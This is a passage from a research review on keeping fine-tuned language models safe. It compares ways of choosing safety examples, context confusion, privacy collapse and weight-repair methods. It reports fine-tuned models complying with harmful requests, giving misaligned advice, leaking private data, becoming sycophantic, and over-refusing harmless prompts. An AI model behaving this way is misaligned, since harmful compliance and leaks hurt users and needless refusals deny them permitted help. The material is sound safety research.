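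With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this was partly because the training data contained too few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The wording of the requests mattered as well as their number. The researchers rewrote questions like "How do I break into a house?" as instructions like "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. A half-and-half mixture worked fairly well, so a developer who doesn't know how users will phrase their requests should probably include both.

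### The harm that remained in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused most harmful requests before fine-tuning, but added the same kind of safety examples to the training data. In the original experiment, fine-tuning had raised the share of seriously harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%.

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | Seriously harmful answers |
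|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Even the best result undid less than half of the damage. Adding 500 safety examples lowered the rate by 12.1 percentage points, after it had risen by 26.3. With 1,000 examples the rate was slightly higher than with 500, though the difference could be due to chance. An unfamiliar writing style probably doesn't explain the limited improvement, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, though perhaps a different version, wrote the safety answers. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the model safe, and that supervised training on a few examples may not reach the same standard.

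They also added safety examples to 100 openly harmful ones and trained for five epochs. Ten safety examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, 50 cut it to 26.4%, and 100 cut it to 23.0%. The original model's rate was 1.8%, so substantial harm remained even with equal numbers of safety and harmful examples.

Other models respond much better. Hsiung and colleagues, for example, prevented most of the harm in a Llama 2 model with 3% safety examples. Developers therefore can't assume that a mixing ratio from one paper will work on another model.

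### Seven ways of choosing the same number

In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues always added one safety example for every 100 task examples, but varied how they chose the safety examples. They used the three models and seven tasks from their preliminary study, with the higher learning rate. The tasks had between 6,861 and 10,240 examples, so each needed only about 70 to 100 safety examples. These came from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails.

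Four of the seven methods appeared in earlier research on safety examples: Paraphrase, self-distillation, and two methods from Pham and colleagues, one that chooses refusals evenly across categories of harm and one that chooses them by how typical they are of each category. The other three were random choice, choosing the longest answers, and the researchers' own method, DataRx. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

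| Safety examples | Llama 3, Aegis | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% | 19.06% | 19.06% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Random | 7.50% | 59.23% | 13.77% | 50.08% | 37.77% | 88.31% |
| Longest answers | 53.74% | 50.19% | 57.25% | 56.74% | 83.11% | 86.44% |
| Self-distillation | 12.22% | 21.50% | 20.72% | 35.38% | 39.90% | 82.21% |
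| Paraphrase | 6.07% | 20.46% | 9.59% | 17.69% | 30.14% | 72.59% |
| Refusals, balanced | 6.04% | 27.89% | 5.65% | 22.65% | 32.90% | 71.72% |
| Refusals, most typical | 6.81% | 31.13% | 7.74% | 27.68% | 32.65% | 69.43% |
| DataRx | 4.31% | 13.70% | 4.64% | 12.29% | 29.96% | 62.43% |

Random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, while random examples from BeaverTails made all three more dangerous than adding nothing. For Llama 3, the difference between the two datasets was more than 50 percentage points.

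### Unsafe answers in the safety data

BeaverTails is a strange source of safety examples because more than half of its answers are unsafe. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected provocative questions for *BeaverTails* and had Alpaca 7B, a model with little safety training, answer them. Paid annotators then labelled 57.32% of the question-answer pairs unsafe in the smaller release and 55.36% in the larger one. The dataset includes unsafe answers on purpose, since it is meant for training moderation models and for teaching models which of two answers people prefer.

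A random sample of 100 pairs would therefore contain about 55 unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues don't say that they filtered their random sample, and they attribute its poor results to "noisy samples". One of the lowest-ranked examples in their paper also suggests that the candidates included unsafe answers. In it, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer goes along with the request.

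If the sample was unfiltered, the 59.23% for Llama 3 mostly shows what happens when a developer adds harmful data by mistake, and it is not good evidence that genuine safety examples backfire. Very little harmful data can be enough to raise the rate sharply. Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% with only 10 harmful examples, although they trained on those alone and for five epochs.

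Aegis has the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 7B answer the requests and noticed that it often complied with harmful ones. They then used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to write 5,200 safe answers, which make up about 30% of the 17,368 pairs. Some are outright refusals, while others explain the consequences or offer a different kind of help. If Zhang and colleagues sampled from all the pairs, the safe answers must have outweighed the unsafe ones, but a developer would do better to remove the unsafe ones first.

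Unsafe answers probably also explain why choosing the longest answers worked so badly. With Aegis, this selection method raised Llama 3's attack success rate to 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for random examples. A refusal can be much shorter than instructions for a crime, so ranking a mixed dataset by length tends to favour compliance. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that refusals depend on an answer's opening words, and that long answers add little to these. That could explain a lack of benefit, but it explains such a large increase in harm less convincingly.

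### Choosing examples the model would get wrong

DataRx favours requests that the model currently handles badly. A model that already refuses to explain how to rob a museum may learn little from another example of that refusal, but more from a refusal of a request it would otherwise have answered.

The method first needs a way to measure how much an answer resembles a refusal. Much as in *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, this time taking them at the end of each answer. This gives a refusal centre, C_r, and a compliance centre, C_c, for every layer. If h is the activation for a new request and answer, its refusal score at that layer is

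cos(h, C_r) − cos(h, C_c)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The score is positive if the pair is more similar to the refusals than to the harmful answers. The researchers averaged it over all the layers, which avoids having to decide which one matters most for safety.

They then had the model write its own answer to each request in the safety dataset. The value of a safety example is

refusal score of the reference answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

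Suppose two examples have reference answers that both score 0.30. If the model's own answer to the first request scores 0.25, the gap is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the model would learn little from that example. If its answer to the second scores −0.10, the gap is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, so DataRx would choose the second example before the first. In a real case from the paper, someone asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The reference answer refuses and scores 0.1402. The model's own answer warns that this is illegal but then makes harmful suggestions, and scores −0.1000. The gap of 0.24 put this example near the top of the ranking.

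A simpler test supports the idea behind the method. Zhang and colleagues split harmful Aegis requests into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two sets differed only in their requests. All three models were safer after training on the hard ones.

They also tested whether the model's own answer needs to be part of the score. Ranking by the gap gave lower attack success rates than ranking by the reference answer alone in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3, the rate fell from 3.36% to 0.67% with Aegis and from 6.74% to 3.22% with BeaverTails. For Mistral with BeaverTails, it fell only from 45.36% to 40.22%.

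### How much the ranking adds

The reduction from 59.23% to 13.70% for Llama 3 overstates the benefit of DataRx's ranking. DataRx chooses only harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas the random sample probably included unsafe answers. Balanced selection is a fairer comparison because it also starts by filtering for refusals.

DataRx beat balanced selection by 9 to 14 percentage points with BeaverTails, depending on the model, but by only 1 to 3 points with Aegis. Its scoring may therefore be most useful for catching weak or mislabelled refusals that a filter lets through. That would also explain why adding balanced BeaverTails refusals left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 slightly less safe than adding no safety examples.

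DataRx had the lowest average in every column of the table, but another method did better in 14 of the 42 combinations of model, task and dataset:

- Paraphrase was better for Llama 3 on HellaSwag with both datasets. With Aegis, it was also better for Mistral on four of the seven tasks. On MedQA, for example, Mistral's rate was 16.32% with Paraphrase and 24.64% with DataRx.
- Balanced selection was better for Qwen2.5 on MATH and WinoGrande with Aegis, although all the rates were below 4%.
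- Random Aegis examples gave Qwen2.5 a rate of 3.19% after training on code, compared with 12.92% for DataRx. This is out of line with the other results and may be a fluke.

Differences of a few points could again be due to chance. Another table in the paper gives different averages for Llama 3 with DataRx, 17.19% instead of 13.70% for BeaverTails and 5.48% instead of 4.31% for Aegis. These discrepancies don't change the overall result, but they make the small lead on Aegis less certain.

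Much depends on the starting model. With safety examples from BeaverTails, Mistral still complied with 62.43% of harmful requests under the best method. With examples from Aegis, DataRx reduced this to 29.96%, well below the 65.5% that Mistral scored on DirectHarm4 before any fine-tuning. The Aegis examples therefore probably taught Mistral to refuse requests it would originally have answered.

The researchers also used DataRx to choose among safety examples written with *GR-SAP*, the replay method. Compared with random choice, this lowered the rate from 11.99% to 3.40% for Llama 3, from 9.97% to 4.73% for Qwen2.5, and from 53.67% to 50.33% for Mistral. Randomly chosen Aegis examples did better than randomly chosen *GR-SAP* examples for Llama 3 and Mistral, so a good public dataset can be as effective as examples made for a particular model.

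### Weak protection for code and translation

With DataRx and Aegis, Llama 3's attack success rate was at most 1.23% after training on five of the seven tasks. After training on Magicoder's code, the rate was 15.00%, down from 28.48% without safety examples. After training on DocBlocks translations, it was 10.58%, down from 13.96%. Mistral still complied with 68.32% of harmful requests after training on the code and 62.68% after training on the translations.

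Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that the number of safety examples overstates how much safety text the model sees. Each DocBlocks answer translates a whole paragraph, so one-sentence refusals make up far less than 1% of the training text. That would fit Llama 3's rate after DocBlocks, which stayed between 10.58% and 15.03% whichever safety examples the researchers added, including random ones from BeaverTails. The explanation fits the code results less well, because random BeaverTails examples raised Llama 3's rate there to 65.90%. A developer whose task has long answers could try a higher mixing ratio, but the main comparison tested only one.

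Adding the safety examples had little effect on task accuracy, with most scores staying within about two points of those for training on the task alone. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell more, from 54.36% to 51.18%, with DataRx examples from BeaverTails. The DataRx accuracy figures for the other two models are less reliable, because they are identical for both safety datasets on six of the seven tasks. Two separate training runs would almost never match like this, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

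### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Zhang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio only for GSM8K. As the attack success rate fell, the models generally refused more of the harmless XSTest questions. A few Aegis examples brought most of the benefit, and adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suggest the model may adapt too closely to the particular risks in the chosen examples. Adding more random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, as one would expect if many of the answers were harmful.

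Choosing hard examples may make over-refusal worse. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* while trying to make two Llama models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that use role-play or invented scenarios to get past refusals. They had the models answer each harmful prompt 64 times and measured its difficulty by the share of harmful answers. They kept the prompts that drew harmful answers only some of the time, and trained on either the hardest half or a random half, paired with the model's own safe answers.

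They then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, each with a normal answer. The harmful half of the data stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the lookalikes. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Training data | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless lookalikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
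| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Without the lookalikes, the model refused almost all harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks and about a third of ordinary harmless prompts. Adding them undid much of this but lowered safety by 3 to 5 percentage points. The smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern but refused more. It still refused 66.2% of the lookalikes after training on the hardest half with lookalikes added.

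When the data included lookalikes, the hardest half gave more protection than the random half but made both models refuse many more new lookalikes. Some of the advantage of hard examples may therefore come from general caution. The same could be true of DataRx, because its main comparison covers attack success and task accuracy but not over-refusal. But the two settings differ a good deal. Gupta and colleagues used more than 1,000 harmful prompts and no task data, while DataRx added about 100 examples to thousands of maths problems or exam questions.

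The rest of the dataset may affect over-refusal too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased the number of harmful requests used to create refusal examples from 50 to 465. They left the amount of general data unchanged, so its share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. A controlled test didn't confirm that the smaller share of general data was the cause. With the refusals held constant, over-refusal was 9.2% when general data made up 10% of the mixture, 5.4% at 30%, 21.2% at 50%, and 9.2% again at 60%. A developer therefore can't rely on general data to offset the refusals and has to measure over-refusal after each change.

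### Choosing data for the original safety training

A model provider can also choose which safety data to use before any customer uploads data. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) looked for a subset of safety data that would make a model's refusals last longer. They trained raw models on that subset, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were openly harmful by default. DataRx instead adds safety examples during the customer's fine-tuning, to a chat model that someone else has already made safe.

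Pharmacist gives each safety example a weight and adjusts the weights w to make this quantity small:

f(θ(w) − α∇h(θ(w)))

Here θ(w) is the model after a training step on the weighted safety examples, and h is the penalty for giving harmful answers. Subtracting α∇h simulates a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. Then f measures the penalty for giving safe answers to 200 requests, so an example gets a high weight if it helps the model keep refusing after the simulated attack.

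The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues used two sources of safety data, BeaverTails and RepNoise-Refusal. Each selection method kept just under half of the examples.

| Safety data used | BeaverTails, clean GSM8K | BeaverTails, 10% harmful | RepNoise-Refusal, clean GSM8K | RepNoise-Refusal, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 57.5% | 62.5% | 2.3% | 19.1% |
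| Random selection | 59.7% | 65.1% | 3.4% | 26.5% |
| Least similar to the task | 76.0% | 78.2% | 4.9% | 23.2% |
| Pharmacist | 55.7% | 61.3% | 2.2% | 21.4% |

Selecting safety examples with Pharmacist was a few points better than selecting them at random and about as good as using all the data. The choice of dataset mattered far more. After clean fine-tuning, models trained on RepNoise-Refusal gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while models trained on BeaverTails did so more than 55% of the time, whichever examples the researchers chose.

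The third row uses the approach of Hsiung and colleagues, who had found that safety data lasted better when it was unlike the customer's task. In this test, their approach did much worse than random selection with BeaverTails and gave mixed results with RepNoise-Refusal. Choosing safety data only because it is unlike the task may leave out some of the best examples.

With BeaverTails, Pharmacist also took longer to choose the examples (3.87 hours) than it saved in safety training, which fell from 3.01 to 1.29 hours. A provider would save time only by using the same selection to train at least three models. A random selection of the same size trains just as quickly and needs no scoring.

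## When clean data and general safety examples are not enough

A developer who corrects every wrong answer and adds plenty of refusal examples can still produce a model that gives harmful advice. This can happen through context confusion, where every training answer is right in its own subject. Refusal examples do little to prevent this because the user's question is innocent.

### Three pairs of subjects

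Bakman and colleagues tested this with three pairs of subjects. For each pair, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write 1,000 training questions with answers in one subject and 1,000 test questions in the other, where the same behaviour would be wrong.

| Training subject | Test subject | Behaviour that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Animal breeding | Gender equality | Selecting by sex |
| Research data and open-source code | User privacy | Keeping and sharing data |
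| Descriptions of risky acts, such as combat or animals jumping from cliffs | Physical safety | Treating danger or force as normal |

The researchers used a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the training answers and removed those it rated as misaligned, generally fewer than 1%. They then trained four small chat models on each subject separately, with three random seeds. A coherent answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored it at least 70 out of 100. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching subject.

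| Test subject | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 3.4% → 51.1% |
| User privacy | 1.0% → 11.9% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 2.2% → 28.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% → 18.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% | 25.8% → 31.4% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

One training example describes how a boxer can break a standoff with a jab, a hook to the ribs and further blows until a knockdown. The matching test question is what a teacher should do after one pupil throws a punch at another. Before training, Llama 3 8B's answer was to separate the pupils, calm them down and call for help. After training, its answer was to put the aggressor in a wrist lock and pin him to the floor.

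On physical safety, the Llama models' rates rose by only about 6 percentage points, but they had started above 20%. Training on the other two subjects lowered Llama 3 8B's rate, to 11.7% after animal breeding and 10.4% after research data. The model trained on risky acts did considerably worse than that, so comparing it only with the model before fine-tuning may understate the effect of the risky content.

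The judge may also have marked some answers down for being short. The training answers were a few sentences long, and the tuned models copied this style, which left less room for the safeguards that the original models listed at length. But short answers can't explain most of the increase, because models trained on similarly short answers about research data gave misaligned answers to at most 5.3% of the gender equality questions.

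### Little change on general tests

The damage stayed mostly within the matching subject. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave more than 2% misaligned answers, and on XSTest's safe questions none gave more than 1.6%. After training on risky acts, three of the models reached 6.2% on 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, up from about 3%, an increase of six to eight answers. The clearest case of harm spreading from one subject to another was in Llama 3.2 3B, whose privacy rate rose from 2.4% to 13.0% after training on risky acts.

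A developer who ran only these general tests would probably approve the models. But all three tests consist of harmless requests. Bakman and colleagues didn't test the models on harmful requests, such as those in HarmBench, so their results don't show whether the models also became less likely to refuse them.

### Test questions that resemble the training data

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each test question together with a training example, often reusing the example's wording. One training question is whether a wildlife survey should filter background sounds out of its recordings or preserve them for later analysis. The matching test question is about background sounds in a smart home's recordings, also "for later analysis". Another model then rewrote the test questions to make them more challenging. The 51.1% rate therefore comes from questions designed to provoke the problem, and real users would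 presumably run into it much less often.

To test how much the effect depended on shared words, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna reword the questions without changing their meaning. In one version, it also had to avoid the 20 words that most encouraged the learned behaviour. On privacy, rewording lowered the rates somewhat, especially for the Llama models, but they stayed well above their starting levels. On gender equality, it reduced the effect substantially in the Qwen models but did not remove it, and on physical safety it made no consistent difference. The models were evidently responding to more than individual words, although the reworded questions still described situations built to match the training data.

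The Dolly dataset provides a more realistic check. The researchers picked out 391 examples in which the answer compares several options and chooses among them. In one, a person starting a low-carbohydrate diet asks which foods to prioritise and which to avoid. The matching test question is whether to prioritise younger or older applicants in a fair hiring decision. After training, Qwen3 8B recommended younger applicants, giving as one reason that they hadn't been out of school as long.

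All four models became more misaligned on these fairness questions after training on the 391 chosen examples than on 391 random ones. The researchers had built the test questions to match the chosen examples, which could have contributed to the difference. To check this, they also drew 10 random sets for each model and wrote matching questions for each. Misalignment rose much less with these sets than with the chosen examples, so a close match between training and test questions isn't enough to cause the effect.

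This is the best evidence that context confusion can arise from data that nobody wrote to cause it. But the researchers trained only on these 391 examples, which are less than 3% of Dolly. In the full dataset, thousands of other examples might weaken their effect. A company whose data consists almost entirely of one kind of recommendation would be closer to the experiment's conditions.

The same judge model also scored every answer, and the researchers don't report checking its scores against human opinions. Some of the answers are debatable. For example, Llama 3 8B's answer about the smart home ignored consent but recommended keeping the recordings under the homeowner's control. The judge gave it 78, not far above the threshold of 70. The increases appeared at every threshold from 50 to 90, but a judge too strict about a particular subject could still have inflated the rates.

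### General and targeted safety examples

Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent context confusion by adding safety examples to the 1,000 training pairs. They added between 500 and 4,000 pairs labelled safe from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public collection covering 19 categories of harm. In a separate test, they added the 2,483 examples from the Bianchi collection.

On the privacy task, neither source reliably helped. The rate stayed high even with four safety examples for every training pair, and it did not fall steadily as the researchers added more. The Qwen models improved modestly on gender equality. The researchers had excluded pairs labelled unsafe, so unsafe answers probably don't explain the privacy failure, though they may explain why BeaverTails failed in *DataRx*. More likely, an answer declining to help with a burglary teaches the model nothing about whether an app should keep its users'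 location history.

Examples from the affected subject worked far better. The researchers set aside some of the test questions, had GPT-5.6 Sol write good answers to them, and added between 10 and 250 of these pairs to the training data. Adding 50 examples, a mixing ratio of 5%, returned the privacy rates to their starting levels. Gender equality took only 25 examples, and physical safety took 50 for the Qwen models and 10 for the Llama models, which had less damage to undo.

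These numbers are probably optimistic. The added examples and the remaining test questions came from the same generated set, so the model was trained on questions very similar to the test questions. Fifty privacy examples that a developer wrote from scratch would be less similar to them.

Good examples can also go into the prompt instead of the training data. The researchers placed 2 to 32 question-and-answer pairs from the affected subject before each test question, which removed nearly all of the misalignment except in Llama 3 8B on gender equality. Telling the model to distinguish carefully between contexts was much less reliable. It lowered the misalignment rate on privacy by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes raised it in the other two subjects, particularly for the Llama models. A developer can add examples after release, when somebody reports a bad answer, without retraining the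 model.

### Finding the affected subject in advance

Both remedies require the developer to know which subject the model will go wrong on. A company building an assistant for wildlife surveys would have to realise that advice about preserving recordings could affect advice about smart homes. If it guessed wrongly and added examples about gender equality, they might not make the model's advice on privacy any safer.

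Judging data by its description is unlikely to be enough. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four raw models to follow one value at a time, drawn from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and measured how much more or less they followed the others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's activations as it applied each value predicted this better (0.45), but left most of the variation unexplained. The study tested values rather than subjects, so it is only indirect evidence about context confusion.

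In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a dataset's side effects without training the model on it. They averaged the model's activations over the dataset, multiplied the average by a scaling factor and added it to the activations while the model answered test questions. In one test, training on data that looked unrelated to pandas raised the rate at which Qwen3 14B named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4% to 30.0%. The method forecast 25.8%. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o detected anything in the data.

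Other forecasts were much worse. The method predicted that training on a different dataset would raise the rate at which the model chose New York as its favourite place from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. The researchers also reported the best result from a range of scaling factors, and a developer wouldn't know before training which factor was best. Someone has to choose the test questions, so the method can check for a suspected problem but can't suggest which subject to suspect.

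Checking a model for changes after training has the same difficulty. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives the original and changed models the same prompts. A language model proposes descriptions of how the answers differ, and the tool tests each description on new prompts. When the researchers told a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the tool identified the persona in every run. However, the tool can find only changes that affect answers to its own prompts. A persona affects many kinds of answer, but the tool might miss a change confined to advice on smart-home recordings. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token, which can reveal a change even on unrelated text.

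### Why similar questions shift together

Bakman and colleagues propose that context confusion occurs because the model represents questions from the two subjects in similar ways. Suppose that h is the list of numbers representing a question inside the model, and that one layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output for the same h changes by

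h(W + ΔW) − hW = hΔW

Similar questions have similar values of h, so the same ΔW changes the model's responses to them in similar ways. Suppose, as an invented example, that h has two numbers: (1.0, 0.2) for a research question, (0.9, 0.3) for an app question and (−0.2, 1.0) for a cooking question. If training adds 0.5 times the first number to the model's tendency to recommend keeping data, that tendency rises by 0.5 for the research question and by 0.45 for the app question, even though the training data never mentioned apps. It falls by 0.1 for the cooking question.

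The measurements fit this account. Before training, the models represented training questions much more like test questions than like ordinary Dolly requests. Training then shifted the representations of the matching questions in similar directions. An untrained model gave many more misaligned answers when the researchers added the training questions' average shift to its representations of the test questions than when they added a random shift.

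They also isolated the direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers in each subject. The three directions were nearly at right angles, whereas earlier research on emergent misalignment had found that directions from different datasets were very similar, with cosines above 0.8. This suggests that the models had learned three separate habits rather than becoming generally malicious, which would explain why general safety examples helped so little.

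To test whether the similarity was a cause, the researchers made the training questions look less like the test questions during training. They calculated the average representation μ of the test questions at each layer and changed every training-question token's representation to

h − λμ

where λ controls the size of the change. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. But the models also learned the training answers less well. Their average penalty on those answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training, so they made about 88% of the usual progress. Some of the benefit could come from weaker learning. Subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

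Side effects of training often seem hard to limit without also limiting what the model learns. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained all of a model's layers, changing the training settings generally reduced unwanted spread to other subjects only by also reducing what the model learned. Training only the final three layers could avoid this trade-off. Bakman and colleagues' method also requires questions from the affected subject to calculate μ, so researchers must still know that subject in advance.

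### Privacy loss in larger models

The models in the context confusion study had at most 8 billion weights, but a similar problem appears in larger commercial models. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, with two answers to each. In the "helpful" version, the assistant used information from emails, files or earlier conversations without asking. In the control version, it either used only the information it had been given or asked permission first.

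They tested the tuned models on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an assistant has seen private information and must decide whether to pass it on. In one, a bank manager asks for help with his son's school project, and his notes contain a customer's account balance. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model protected the information.

| Model | Before training | After "helpful" data | After control data |
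|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |

This very large drop probably exaggerates the loss of judgement. The models could answer only yes or no to whether sharing the information was acceptable, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 1.6% suggests that GPT-4o mini had learned to say yes almost regardless of the scenario. On a second test, where the models wrote whole messages, the average drop was only 15%. Goel and colleagues also describe the loss after control training as below 1.5%, but their own table lists a fall of 16 percentage points for GPT-4o.

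The "helpful" data may also not have been benign. It was generated with instructions to write answers that crossed privacy boundaries while seeming helpful, and to note which norm each answer violated. A careful reviewer might well have rejected these answers, so this part of the study resembles the experiments with subtly wrong advice.

The results for existing datasets are more relevant to an ordinary developer. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of supportive conversations, lowered the PrivacyLens score by 24.3% of its original value for GPT-4o mini and 20.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Real customer-support conversations lowered the scores by 17.1% and 18.9%, respectively. Even code with added statements that print internal variables lowered them by about 20%, while GSM8K's maths problems had almost no effect. Training on either set of conversations changed the models' results on AgentHarm,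 a test of explicitly malicious tasks, by at most 2%, so a company that tested only how the models handled harmful requests would have missed the loss of privacy.

Screening the training data partly prevented the drop. The researchers scored each example, presumably with an open model, by how far it pushed the activations away from those for privacy-protecting answers. Removing the worst 10% of EmpatheticDialogues reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. They report no comparison with removing a random 10%. Developers can also use this kind of screening only once they know that privacy is at risk.

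Mixing in good examples helped less than it had in the context confusion study. GPT-4o mini's PrivacyLens score still fell by 65.0% when control answers replaced half of the "helpful" data, compared with 98.1% when they replaced none. The control answers concerned office tasks, whereas Bakman and colleagues had added examples that closely resembled their test questions. This may explain why 50 examples were enough in their study, but replacing half of the data was not enough here.

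Goel and colleagues attribute the loss of privacy to a conflict between being helpful and respecting boundaries, which weakens what the model had learned about permission. Bakman and colleagues suggest that it may instead be a special case of context confusion, in which the model no longer distinguishes between situations where sharing is and isn't appropriate. Neither study tests the two explanations against each other.

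Changing the tone of training data can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. Training five models, including GPT-4o, on these answers raised their error rates on factual and medical questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when users stated a false belief. Three of the models were also trained separately on cold, concise versions of the same answers and did about as well as before or better, so the warm style probably caused the errors. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so adding examples of refusals would not have addressed the errors.

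Fine-tuning can also change what a model can do. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless chemistry data can raise dangerous capability. Refusal examples do not address that increase.

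## Curation compared with other safeguards

A developer who wants to preserve a model's refusals can change the training data, change the training procedure, or repair the weights afterwards. In the few studies that compare these options, adding ordinary safety examples prevents most of the harm, and the methods that do slightly better usually need safety examples too.

### Fine-tuning on telecoms questions

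In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on telecoms questions and answers, which few people would expect to make a model dangerous. They used three datasets, TeleData (about 600,000 pairs), TeleQnA (about 8,000) and TSpecLLM (80), and kept a fifth of each for testing. The material comes from technical standards and engineering practice, with many lists, tables and formulas.

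For the safety test, telecoms experts compiled TeleHarm, a list of 125 harmful requests. It covers radio equipment, access and authentication, the core network, operators' infrastructure, and privacy and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). The researchers also used DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI, with Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge.

They compared three remedies. The first was to mix refusals from the Bianchi collection into each dataset: 2,500 for TeleData, 1,000 for TeleQnA and 10 for TSpecLLM, a mixing ratio of about 0.5% for TeleData and 16% for the other two.

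The other two remedies, SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE, repair the weights after training. Both subtract the raw model's weights from the chat model's, which gives a rough picture of what safety training changed in each layer. They then look for layers where the fine-tuning update points too far away from that change. SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the update that lines up with it. SafeMERGE blends the update with one from a copy of the model fine-tuned on 1,000 safety examples:

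ΔW_new = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

The best α was 0.7. If the task raised a weight by 0.010 and the safety examples lowered it by 0.002, the merged change is 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × (−0.002) = 0.0064.

These are the shares of unsafe answers on TeleHarm:

| Data and model | Before | Telecoms data only | Safety examples added | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleData, Llama 2 7B | 2.3% | 28.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
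| TeleData, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| TeleData, Qwen2 7B | 7.0% | 26.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| TeleQnA, Llama 2 7B | 2.3% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| TeleQnA, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 16.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| TeleQnA, Qwen2 7B | 7.0% | 14.5% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| TSpecLLM, Llama 2 7B | 2.3% | 14.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| TSpecLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 16.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
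| TSpecLLM, Qwen2 7B | 7.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% |

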